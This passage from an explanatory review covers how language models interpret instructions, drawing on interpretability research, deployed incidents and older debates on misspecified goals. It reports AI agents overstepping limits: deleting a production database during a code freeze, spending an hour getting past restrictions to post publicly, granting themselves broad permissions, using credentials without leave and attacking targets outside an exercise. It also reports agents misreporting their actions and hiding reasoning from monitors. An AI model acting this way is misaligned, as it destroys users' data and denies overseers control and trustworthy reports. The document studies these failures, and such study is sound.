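To see how common sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. If A and B are the sets of features active in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (Anthropic, 2025) compares the features that are active when a model reads a paragraph with those active when it reads a translation, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

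### What the sharing means for translation

A model with features shared across languages can translate a Chinese word into French through its meaning, without having learned that the two words correspond. This fits the high pass rates of strong models on round-trip translations through East Asian languages.

A model can share features across languages and still have the wrong meaning. If it takes Bar-Hillel's "pen" to be a writing pen, the shared features will carry that mistake into every language. The experiments with opposites used single common words, and they tested sentence completion, not translation.

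English has a special role in many models. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 Chinese text and applied its final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. Baichuan-2, which is trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. BLOOM's training data were more balanced, and no language dominated its middle layers, but a text and its translation still produced similar activations. A model can therefore have shared representations without relying on English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features shared across languages, but these had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages, as if English were the default output. A model that relies on English might lose distinctions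 that English doesn't make, such as *tu* and *vous*, but these experiments did not test that.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) looked at why models do worse in languages other than English. It found weak features in the late layers, which help choose words in the right language, and weak grouping of meanings in the middle layers. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also favours English, so the early layers have to reassemble words in other languages. The tokenizer and late-layer problems affect how words get into and out of the shared space, but the weak grouping affects the meanings themselves. If the same is true of Quechua and Guarani, the poor round-trip results for those languages could reflect shallower understanding as well as poor writing.

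### What a model can state and what guides its output

A model's explanation of how it did a task can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its activations instead showed one set of features estimating the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which internal content a model can put into words, and whether the same content guides the rest of its output. They measured how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and token position t affects the last layer's activations at that position and later ones (t′ ≥ t), averaged over a thousand prompts:

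J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Combining J_ℓ with the model's output step gives a direction in the activations for each token. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. Researchers can use these directions to list words that are active inside the model, even if it never writes them, and to swap one word for another.

In one example, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" was active in its middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

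A model that had only learned that "webs" and "legs" go with "8" should not have switched to "6", so the successful swaps are good evidence of an intermediate step. The failures could mean that the model reached the answer in another way, or that the method didn't capture the concept properly. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it worked out "Texas" and then "Austin", but also used a more direct association. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

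The most relevant experiment used eight passages whose language was clear but never named. When the passage was in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when the passage contained a French sentence.

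"Spanish" was active in all of these tasks before the swap, so a probe would have found it each time. Only the intervention showed that the model used it to answer questions about the language but not to continue the text. The model must have relied on other information to keep writing in Spanish.

This helps explain why asking a model to restate an instruction is a weak check on whether the model will follow it. The restatement and the action can depend on different activations. They can also depend on the same ones, as when the answer about the author depended on the language the model would have named. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use this kind of content for reports and flexible reasoning but not for routine processing, though the researchers can't predict which tasks will count as routine.

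In another experiment, models copied a sentence unrelated to a given topic. The topic was active less often in models told to ignore it than in models told to think about it, but more often than in models given neither instruction. Telling models "don't think about" the topic suppressed it less than telling them to "ignore" it. A prohibition can therefore activate what it forbids, though the model may still keep it out of its output.

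In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but it did much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 on translation and questions requiring several steps. Sonnet's translations therefore seem to depend on the removed content more than its judgements of sentiment do.

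### A count that does not reach the answer

A model can also contain the information it needs for an answer and still get the answer wrong. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, a list of ten "apple"s separated by spaces. The model's answer depended on how the prompt asked for the count:

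| Wording of the request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears in this list | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear in the following list | 10 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" in this sequence | 10 |
| Count "apple" in | 8 |
| The list first, then: How many times does "apple" appear? | 8 |

With the first wording, separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also changed the answer from 14 to 10.

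Venkatesh fitted probes to the activations for 13 prompts with between 3 and 15 repetitions, each time leaving out one prompt and predicting its count. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, was above 0.99 in the early and middle layers and still 0.93 in the last layer. The logit lens showed 10 as the leading number after layers 24 and 25, before part of layer 26 changed it to 14. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but this part of layer 26 overwrites it.

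The interventions only partly support this conclusion. When Venkatesh set the output of the suspected part to zero, the model answered 14. When Venkatesh instead replaced that output with its average for lists of different words, the model answered 11. Both changes moved the answer closer to the correct 10, so this part contributes to the error, but it can't be the only cause. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten words, and removing the suspected part didn't change its answer.

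The probes may also have measured prompt length rather than the number of apples, because every extra "apple" lengthened the prompts used to fit them. A list of nine apples and a banana would help to separate the two, because it is as long as a list of ten apples but contains only nine. Venkatesh gave the models such a list without fitting probes to it, and all five models tested gave the wrong answer when the words were separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B, which had correctly counted ten apples, answered 10 again.

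The two wordings that produced the right answer don't prove that the model counted either. Venkatesh tried the rewordings only on a list of ten, and 10 is common enough that a model might guess it. Testing each wording on lists of seven, ten and thirteen would show whether the answers match the length of the list.

If Venkatesh is right despite these doubts, the model understood the request and had the correct count but failed to use it, which would be an execution failure rather than a misreading. A tester who saw only the outputs might conclude that the model had misread the request, because it succeeded when the request was reworded. The same reasoning pointed to misreading in the example of the office assistant and the invoices. Rewording can change how a model interprets a request, but it can also change whether the model uses information it already has.

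This makes it hard to say whether the model understands how many apples there are. A person who counts ten apples and writes "14" by mistake will usually agree that the answer is 10 when asked to check. Llama-3.2-3B's error is not a random slip of this kind, because it gave 14 every time with that wording. Its response suggests that it did not follow the meaning of the request, but its activations may have contained everything it needed. If the model already has the count and doesn't use it, teaching it to count would not do much to fix the error.

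### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Their results show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use shared concepts, but not how often it does. Even in those examples, the replacement model only approximates the original, and it doesn't explain the attention heads, which carried much of the influence from the antonym features to the answer "large".

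People may also read too much into features. A feature labelled "antonym" might respond to something narrower, such as an adjective in quotation marks near the word "opposite". Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their labels before measuring the interventions' effects, so the results could have contradicted the labels. A successful swap shows that the features had the effects expected from their labels on those prompts, but not that they match the human concept of an opposite in general.

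The same caution applies to the term "global workspace", which comes from a theory of human consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels with the brain but also important differences, such as the lack of sustained feedback between brain-like regions. The result with the Spanish passages doesn't depend on this comparison. Anthropic invited the commentary, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on its closed models. However, in the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on an openly released model.

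The most serious gap for instructions is that the method of Gurnee and colleagues lists single words without showing how they fit together. They point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without revealing how the model relates them. For "Archive last year's invoices, but leave the unpaid ones where they are", the list might contain "archive", "leave" and "unpaid" whether the model had understood the instruction or was about to archive the unpaid invoices and leave the rest.

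## Instruction failures in deployed systems

Most of the tests so far use short tasks for which the tester knows the right response in advance. Users of a deployed system may leave it working for hours on a request that took seconds to write, and its mistakes can destroy real data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had observed.

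Laboratory tests can miss such failures because the failures are rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The company kept each conversation up to the last turn and had its new model, GPT-6 Astra, regenerate that turn with simulated tools. An automatic monitor found 34 cases (0.063 per cent) of behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A test of 500 similar tasks would have about a 73 per cent chance of containing no such case (0.99937⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73). Testers can choose harder tasks to raise the rate, but the results then no longer show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

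The cause of a failure is much harder to identify in real use than in controlled tests. An incident usually happens once, with one wording, and nobody has repeated the task with the instruction reworded or altered. The full log is often private. People also publicise disasters more than tasks that went well, so a collection of incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Even OpenAI, which had its own records, could not reliably reproduce unwanted actions by replaying the tasks, because the model's output is partly random and the company could not rebuild the original environments exactly. Classifying an incident as misreading, execution failure or disregard is therefore a judgement about which explanation fits best.

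### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent deleted his company's production database, which held live data. SFist (2025) reported that the agent later called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

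The agent most likely understood its instructions and disregarded them. A very literal reader could take "code freeze" alone to cover the program's code but not its data, but the agent was also told to show every change first, which included changes to data. The agent may have mistaken the production database for a development copy, and Fortune (2025) reported that Replit later began separating the two automatically. But the agent should have shown Lemkin the change in either case, which counts against a simple mix-up as the explanation.

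The agent's own apology is the main evidence that it had understood the rule, but this evidence is weak. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a message in which the agent told Lemkin it understood that he did not want database changes without permission. By then he had complained, so an agent that had never taken the rule into account could have written the same message. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then restored. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A person might explain a mistake that way, but the phrase is not reliable evidence of what happened inside the model.

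### A result posted in the wrong place

In one of the failures in OpenAI's report, the long-running model had conflicting instructions while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions say to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions intended to keep it from reaching outside systems, then posted its results on GitHub.

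If the model thought the contest's rules outranked OpenAI's instruction, it misread which text had authority over it, much like a translator that answers a question in the text instead of translating it. But the word "only" makes that reading unlikely, and the restrictions were a second sign that the model should not post publicly. The model continued for an hour despite both, which fits disregard better. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the model may instead have lost track of the Slack instruction by the time it had a result to post. The report does not describe the model's reasoning about that instruction, so disregard is only the most likely explanation.

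Earlier models apparently tried to post on GitHub too, since OpenAI writes that they gave up on that part of the task. They may have handled the two instructions as the new model did and failed to post only because they were less persistent. They would have passed a test that recorded where the results ended up. A system can therefore become more dangerous without getting worse at reading instructions, because it becomes able to complete a mistaken action that earlier systems attempted but could not finish.

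The mistake also had consequences it would not have had in a simulated task. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The same report describes what was probably an execution failure. Many of the model's search processes had frozen, and every new command hung. The model tried to clear the frozen processes with a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, including those working normally. The command timed out, so it did no harm. The aim was sensible and nothing suggests that the model had misread its task, but the method was far too broad.

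### Requests that leave permission open

Some requests are too incomplete for anyone to judge whether the system misread them. In one of the simulated Codex tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them, request reviews, and merge the changes when they met the required conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the user's chat, code and task-tracking systems and switched off approval for individual actions. The helper needed some permissions and would have been of little use if it had to wait for approval at every step, but the user had not said how much freedom it should have.

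In another task, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. To investigate, Astra used a service's secret credential to read Slack messages, though OpenAI found nothing in the conversation that explicitly allowed this. Most people would probably expect an assistant to ask first. That expectation is part of the request's intended meaning, even though the request doesn't state it.

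OpenAI thinks most such behaviour in coding comes from a mix of overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively, meaning that the model treats an action as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. This is a kind of misreading when the speaker's wishes are obvious, but when they are unclear, it is better described as settling an open question in favour of finishing the task.

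Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, recommends testing a prompt by showing it to a colleague who has little background on the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. An investigator could similarly check whether a request was too vague by asking several people what it allowed. If they disagreed, it would be unfair to say that the model misread the request.

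The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra are too general to show whether its failures came from permissive reading, disregard or vague requests. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission. The accounts give neither the wording of the limits nor the details of any one case.

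The accounts suggest why the problem is hard to remove. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at avoiding "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete). Training that rewards a model for pushing through obstacles may also teach it to push through those that someone put there on purpose.

### Literal reading as a product choice

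The clearest misreadings in AI developers' own documents come from models that take an instruction too literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes an example from code review. A developer writes "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick" in the prompt. Earlier models followed this loosely and reported most of what they found. Claude Opus 4.8 may examine the code just as thoroughly but leave out the bugs it finds and considers less serious. The developer sees fewer bugs and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them.

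The model found the bugs and followed the instruction more faithfully than its predecessors did, so this is neither an execution failure nor disregard. If the developer only wanted to avoid complaints about spacing and variable names, the model misread "don't nitpick" by setting the bar too high, but if the developer wanted only the most serious bugs, the model was right. Anthropic suggests asking for every bug with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list in a separate step.

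OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests telling the model that "can you…" and "help me…" are requests to do the work, and that it should not stop after acknowledging that it can. A model that only replies "Yes" to "Can you fix this test?" has answered the literal question correctly but has not fixed the test. The guide says its suggested prompts address behaviour observed with GPT-6 Astra, but it does not say how often this happens.

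In both cases, the model follows the literal meaning of the instruction but misses the intended one, unlike a robot that opens the window whenever a command contains "open" and "window". In Bender and Koller's terms, the model gets from the expression to its conventional meaning but not from there to what the speaker wants. A sensitivity test would not detect this failure, because the model would respond correctly to every change in the literal meaning.

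Developers present literal reading partly as an advantage. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 does not extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user did not make, particularly at lower effort settings. A user who wants the same format in every section has to say so. This literal reading makes the model more predictable for companies that have tuned their prompts carefully. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly states that the model interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". The guide advises developers to keep words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, and to give the model criteria for decisions that require judgement, such as when to search or ask a question.

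The same request can also have different correct readings in different products. Anthropic's general guide warns that a model asked "Can you suggest some changes?" will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted it to make them. The guide offers developers one standing instruction to make changes by default and infer what the user probably wants, and an opposite one to change nothing without a clear request. A model that edits a file in response to the question is therefore following its instructions in one product and overstepping them in another, and the user may not know which instruction applies.

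A model can follow instructions too literally and also take too much freedom with them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model might follow "only report high-severity issues" literally, but also that it can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. Literal reading can contribute to both problems, because it narrows a request but leaves open anything a prohibition doesn't mention. An assistant that takes "Don't edit the report" literally might leave a typo in the report uncorrected but still delete the file.

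These are all developers' descriptions of their own products, written to help customers, and they include no measurements. They are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, since companies have little reason to invent it, but they don't show how common it is.

### Rules that disappear during long tasks

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record of a task grows too long, the software around it usually replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary lists the files the agent has changed and the tests that still fail but omits the user's instruction from three hours earlier not to touch the customer records, the model continues the task without that rule.

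If the agent then changes the records, it has not misread or disregarded the rule, because the rule is no longer in the text the model receives. This is closest to an execution failure, like that of the office assistant that had no access to the payment records. Someone who sees only the deleted records might still think the agent disregarded the rule.

*Governance Decay* (2026) measured how often compaction deleted standing rules, and how often agents then broke them, across seven model families and four compaction methods. Passing the rules on unchanged, outside the summary, reduced violations to 0 per cent and added about 47 tokens. This suggests that those violations happened because the rules were lost, rather than because agents misread or disregarded them. The paper also reports situations in which a simple version of this remedy still fails.

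*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests on a set of tasks called ConPACT, in which summaries kept an average of only 17 per cent of the users' constraints. Adding a separate step to extract and store the constraints preserved most of them.

Even a much better summariser could lose a rule over a long task, because small losses build up over repeated summaries as they do over a chain of translations. If a rule had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each summary, independently of the others, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In practice, a prominent rule will probably survive every summary, while an instruction given in passing, as people often give them in conversation, may disappear in the first.

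Benchmarks may understate the problem, because when a benchmark keeps its task description in a file, an agent can reread it after a summary drops it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which tested five compaction methods with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, notes that much of the text in real sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else.

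Models can also lose track of a rule that is still in their context. OpenAI trained its long-running model specifically to remember instructions, and it reports that the model then stayed within its limits for longer. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5 follows instructions consistently throughout its million-token context window, but its guide gives no figures. Even if the claim is right, it does not cover rules that a summary has left out.

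### Telling misreading from disregard

Investigators first need to check the log to see whether the rule was still in the model's text when it acted. If it was, they can use three further checks, though each has a weakness.

They can ask the model what the instruction meant, but in the Replit case the answer came too late to be much use. It would be better to give a fresh copy of the model the record up to just before the mistake and ask what the rules allowed. A correct answer would show that the model could read the rule correctly in that situation, but not that the same reading guided the action. In their experiment with the Spanish passages, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model's report and its behaviour can depend on different activations. For cases in which the model pauses or departs from what the user wanted, OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 suggests making it name the file responsible,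 quote the relevant line, and separate what the line requires from its own interpretation. The user can then at least check that the line exists.

Recorded reasoning is better evidence because the model produces it before it acts. A model that writes "the user said not to post this publicly" and then posts it has probably not misread the instruction. The absence of such a sentence shows much less. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. It can also do more without writing any reasoning. In the simulation of Codex tasks, OpenAI reported 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor relied on the models' reasoning to identify bad behaviour, so some of the difference may come from Astra revealing less.

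The third check is to repeat the rule, or state it more explicitly, and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI ran a similar test using simulated office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Models did the tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often they caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome.

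| Model | Without the written policy (%) | With the written policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy cut the failure rates of the three older models by more than half, so many of their failures probably happened because nobody had stated the rule. Some of the remaining failures may be disregard for the policy, but OpenAI also filled the tasks with similar-looking items, so a model could have understood the policy and still chosen the wrong item.

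This check is weak because repeating a rule also emphasises it. A model that disregards a rule mentioned once may follow it when the user insists, so better behaviour after a repetition doesn't prove that the model had misread the rule the first time.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute show how the checks can support different conclusions. The institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop suggests that Astra had taken silence as permission. But in a set of runs chosen because such behaviour was more likely, Astra always considered what was in scope in its reasoning, and often went ahead anyway.

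Both results make sense if Astra considered the limits, found them unclear, and chose the reading that let it continue, which matches OpenAI's description of permissive reading. Another finding is harder to explain this way. Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning had identified them as automated. A model that asks for permission has evidently recognised that it may need it, so going ahead without an answer is the best evidence of disregard in these cases. However, Astra's reasoning frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it went ahead only when it had correctly concluded that nothing real was at stake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it treats a user's limits in real work. The institute is running further experiments to find out.

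## What shallow or deep understanding implies for misread commands

Suppose an office assistant has handled "Cancel my three o'clock" correctly hundreds of times. If it relies on shallow processing, it may cancel the meeting when its user writes "Cancel the reminder for my three o'clock", and do nothing when she writes "I can't make it at three, please let them know." She can't easily predict either mistake, because she judges whether commands are alike by their meaning, while the assistant's response depends on how closely the words match training data she has never seen.

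A system with deep processing would read all three messages correctly. Its next action would depend on what its training led it to pursue. If its developer had counted every meeting that took place as a success, the assistant might understand that she wanted to cancel but still propose a new time to the others.

Errors from shallow processing should depend on the wording, so that some phrasings of a command work and others don't, while errors from a wrong aim should favour the same outcome however the command is phrased. The permissive readings that OpenAI reports consistently favour finishing the task. This suggests such an aim but doesn't prove it, because a system trained mostly on commands to go ahead could learn the same tendency from surface patterns in those commands.

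The remedies differ too. Training on paraphrases removed most of the trouble one robot policy had with reworded commands, but it would not help a system that already interprets every wording correctly but pursues a different goal.

### A wish with side effects

Long before anyone could give a computer an open-ended command in English, researchers were arguing about whether a very capable machine would carry out such commands in absurd ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until an outcome gets through. The user gives each outcome x a probability r(x) of causing a reset. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of x, its probability with the pump running is

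P′(x) ∝ P(x) × (1 − r(x))

With r at 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user uses a photograph to identify her to the pump and makes r fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far away. An explosion is initially unlikely, but it can become the most likely outcome if r falls steeply enough with distance. The user could rule out explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Human rescuers never consider such plans, so it doesn't occur to anyone to forbid them. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

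The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" doesn't take instructions in English, so it can't misread a sentence. It does exactly what the user specified, but the specification leaves out most of what the user wanted. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how much one would have to get an AI to want, not about what an AI could understand.

In the 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a superintelligent machine would understand its makers' intentions and still act on the goal they had actually given it. They couldn't avoid this by telling it to adopt better values once it understood them. Bensinger's reason, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), is that someone has to write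 that instruction in code too, at a time when the machine can't yet work out what it is supposed to mean.

### Would a capable machine act on an absurd reading?

The nanny in Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) is a machine that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that such scenarios are incoherent. He found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it believed that benevolence could mean doing something to people violently against their will.

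Such a machine would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. When its programmers protest, it has good reason to suspect a mistake. It would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question to carry on regardless, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine can't coherently hold that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes. Loosemore expected a machine built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

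A reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the paper, accepts that the machine would listen to the protests and learn from them that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. But this wouldn't change its behaviour, because nobody built it to do what its programmers want.

The reply finds a gap in Loosemore's argument. A machine that knows it makes mistakes has a reason to check whether its plan will achieve its goal, but not a reason to adopt someone else's goal. A chess program may correctly predict that its opponent wants to keep her queen, and it will still take the queen. The argument is weak against a machine with the wrong goal, but it does work against persistent misreading by a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is then direct evidence that its plan will fail.

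Loosemore also discussed "checking code", a part of the program that would supply the right aim by comparing the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called the idea extremely good, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine ordered to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains first.

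Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different instructions in mind. "Maximise the programmers' satisfaction" rewards tampering with the programmers, while "do nothing until they have agreed" forbids tampering with them before they answer. Loosemore is right about the second instruction if the machine really has it. Yudkowsky adds that people can also get the checking code wrong.

Loosemore expected the absurd behaviour only from machines that deduce actions from explicit goals. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints act at once, and compared them to neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks and seldom carry out commands in grotesque ways, which gives his view some support. But they still go further than their users want, as GPT-6 Astra did when it attacked targets outside a simulated exercise.

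### Do language models count against the old fears?

Barnett argued that GPT-4's behaviour was evidence against part of the earlier case. A person may fail to do what you want because your instructions don't capture it, or because they don't want to obey. On Barnett's reading, MIRI had expected both problems to be hard for AI. He cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI described the cartoon where Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

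GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what Barnett meant, even when he had literally written something else. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and anyone could ask it to. Barnett argued that one of the two problems, stating what people want in a form a machine can use, had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

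In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting those values into the system's preferences, and that their complexity matters because it makes this harder. Others replied that his older writing, including the story of the burning building, had sounded like a warning about misunderstood instructions.

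Bensinger expected knowledge to come more easily than the right preferences because a system's predictions fail when it has a false belief. Nothing comparable happens when it has the wrong preferences, since it can be excellent at astrophysics while being indifferent to human welfare.

One commenter objected that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct in as much detail as factual errors. Bensinger replied with the example of a system whose developers want it to maximise the number of diamonds. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi and believes that producing diamonds is the best way to do so. It would act exactly as the developers wanted, so training would not correct its goal.

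The commenter's point holds for behaviour that developers can see and judge, and training on such behaviour made current models as obedient as they are. Bensinger's example concerns situations that didn't come up in training, or in which nobody could tell good conduct from bad. Barnett's evidence comes mostly from ordinary requests, so it doesn't cover those situations. It does count heavily against the idea that a machine able to hold a conversation would flood the room when asked to fill a cauldron. Models still take some instructions too literally, as when the Claude model left out bugs because a developer had written "don't nitpick", but the consequences in that case were mild.

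Another commenter asked how anyone could know that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Its answers to ethical questions can't settle this, for much the same reason that "Open the window" can't separate shallow from deep processing. A tester would have to keep the command the same and change what the system gains by breaking it. For example, they could give a coding assistant the instruction "Fix this bug without editing the tests" twice, once with an easy bug and once with a bug so hard that editing the tests is the only quick way to make them pass. If the assistant edits the tests only in the second case, it is unlikely to have misread the instruction, because the wording was the same both times. If it couldn't fix the bug, it should have reported that.

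The harm a slightly wrong aim can do depends on what the system is for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay, argues that developers need AI that follows instructions in safe ways, not AI with long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the limit. This leaves more room for error. The Outcome Pump is dangerous largely because it maximises a single measure. A system that stops to ask when a plan looks strange could do little damage even with imperfect aims, as long as it recognises when to stop.

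### Restating the command

A simple check is to have the system describe the result of a command before acting on it. Suppose a user asks it to archive last year's invoices but leave the unpaid ones. If the system replies, "I will archive last year's invoices and leave the unpaid ones," the user can't tell what it took "unpaid" to mean. A reply of "I will archive 212 invoices, including 14 with payment due next month" shows that it took "unpaid" to mean "overdue".

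If a model checks its own restatement against the command without involving the user, it is likely to read the command the same way both times and so miss any misreading. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misreads 2 per cent of commands. If a separate checker also misread 2 per cent, independently of the model, both would be wrong on about 4 commands in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.02). If the model checked itself and repeated its misreading nine times out of ten, 180 in 10,000 would go undetected (0.02 × 0.9).

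In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter listed the advantages of letting an AI system consult a built-in language model. Unlike a person on the telephone, the model would share the system's knowledge and all of its reasoning. That is useful for advice but a drawback for checking, because the model would also share the system's mistakes. A different model is a better checker to the extent that its errors differ, but models trained on similar text may well share errors.

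A system's restatement of a command can hide a misreading, just as a back translation can hide a bad forward translation. Even if the restatement is correct, the system may not follow it when it acts. The user therefore learns more from a preview of the action, such as a list of the files the system is about to move.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking the user takes time, so a system shouldn't ask about everything. If p is the chance of misreading a command, L the loss from acting on the misreading and c the cost of asking, a question that removes the misreading is worthwhile when

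p × L > c

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that would take 500 minutes to repair. The expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes, so a two-minute question saves eight minutes on average. With a mistake this large, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2 / 500, or 0.4 per cent. If the mistake would take only ten minutes to repair, the expected loss at 2 per cent is 0.2 minutes, and the system should go ahead without asking.

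Some questions do not resolve the misreading. If q is the share of misreadings that the question would resolve, the condition becomes q × p × L > c. In the example, the two sides are equal when the question resolves one misreading in five (0.2 × 0.02 × 500 = 2). A vague question such as "Is that all right?" may resolve fewer.

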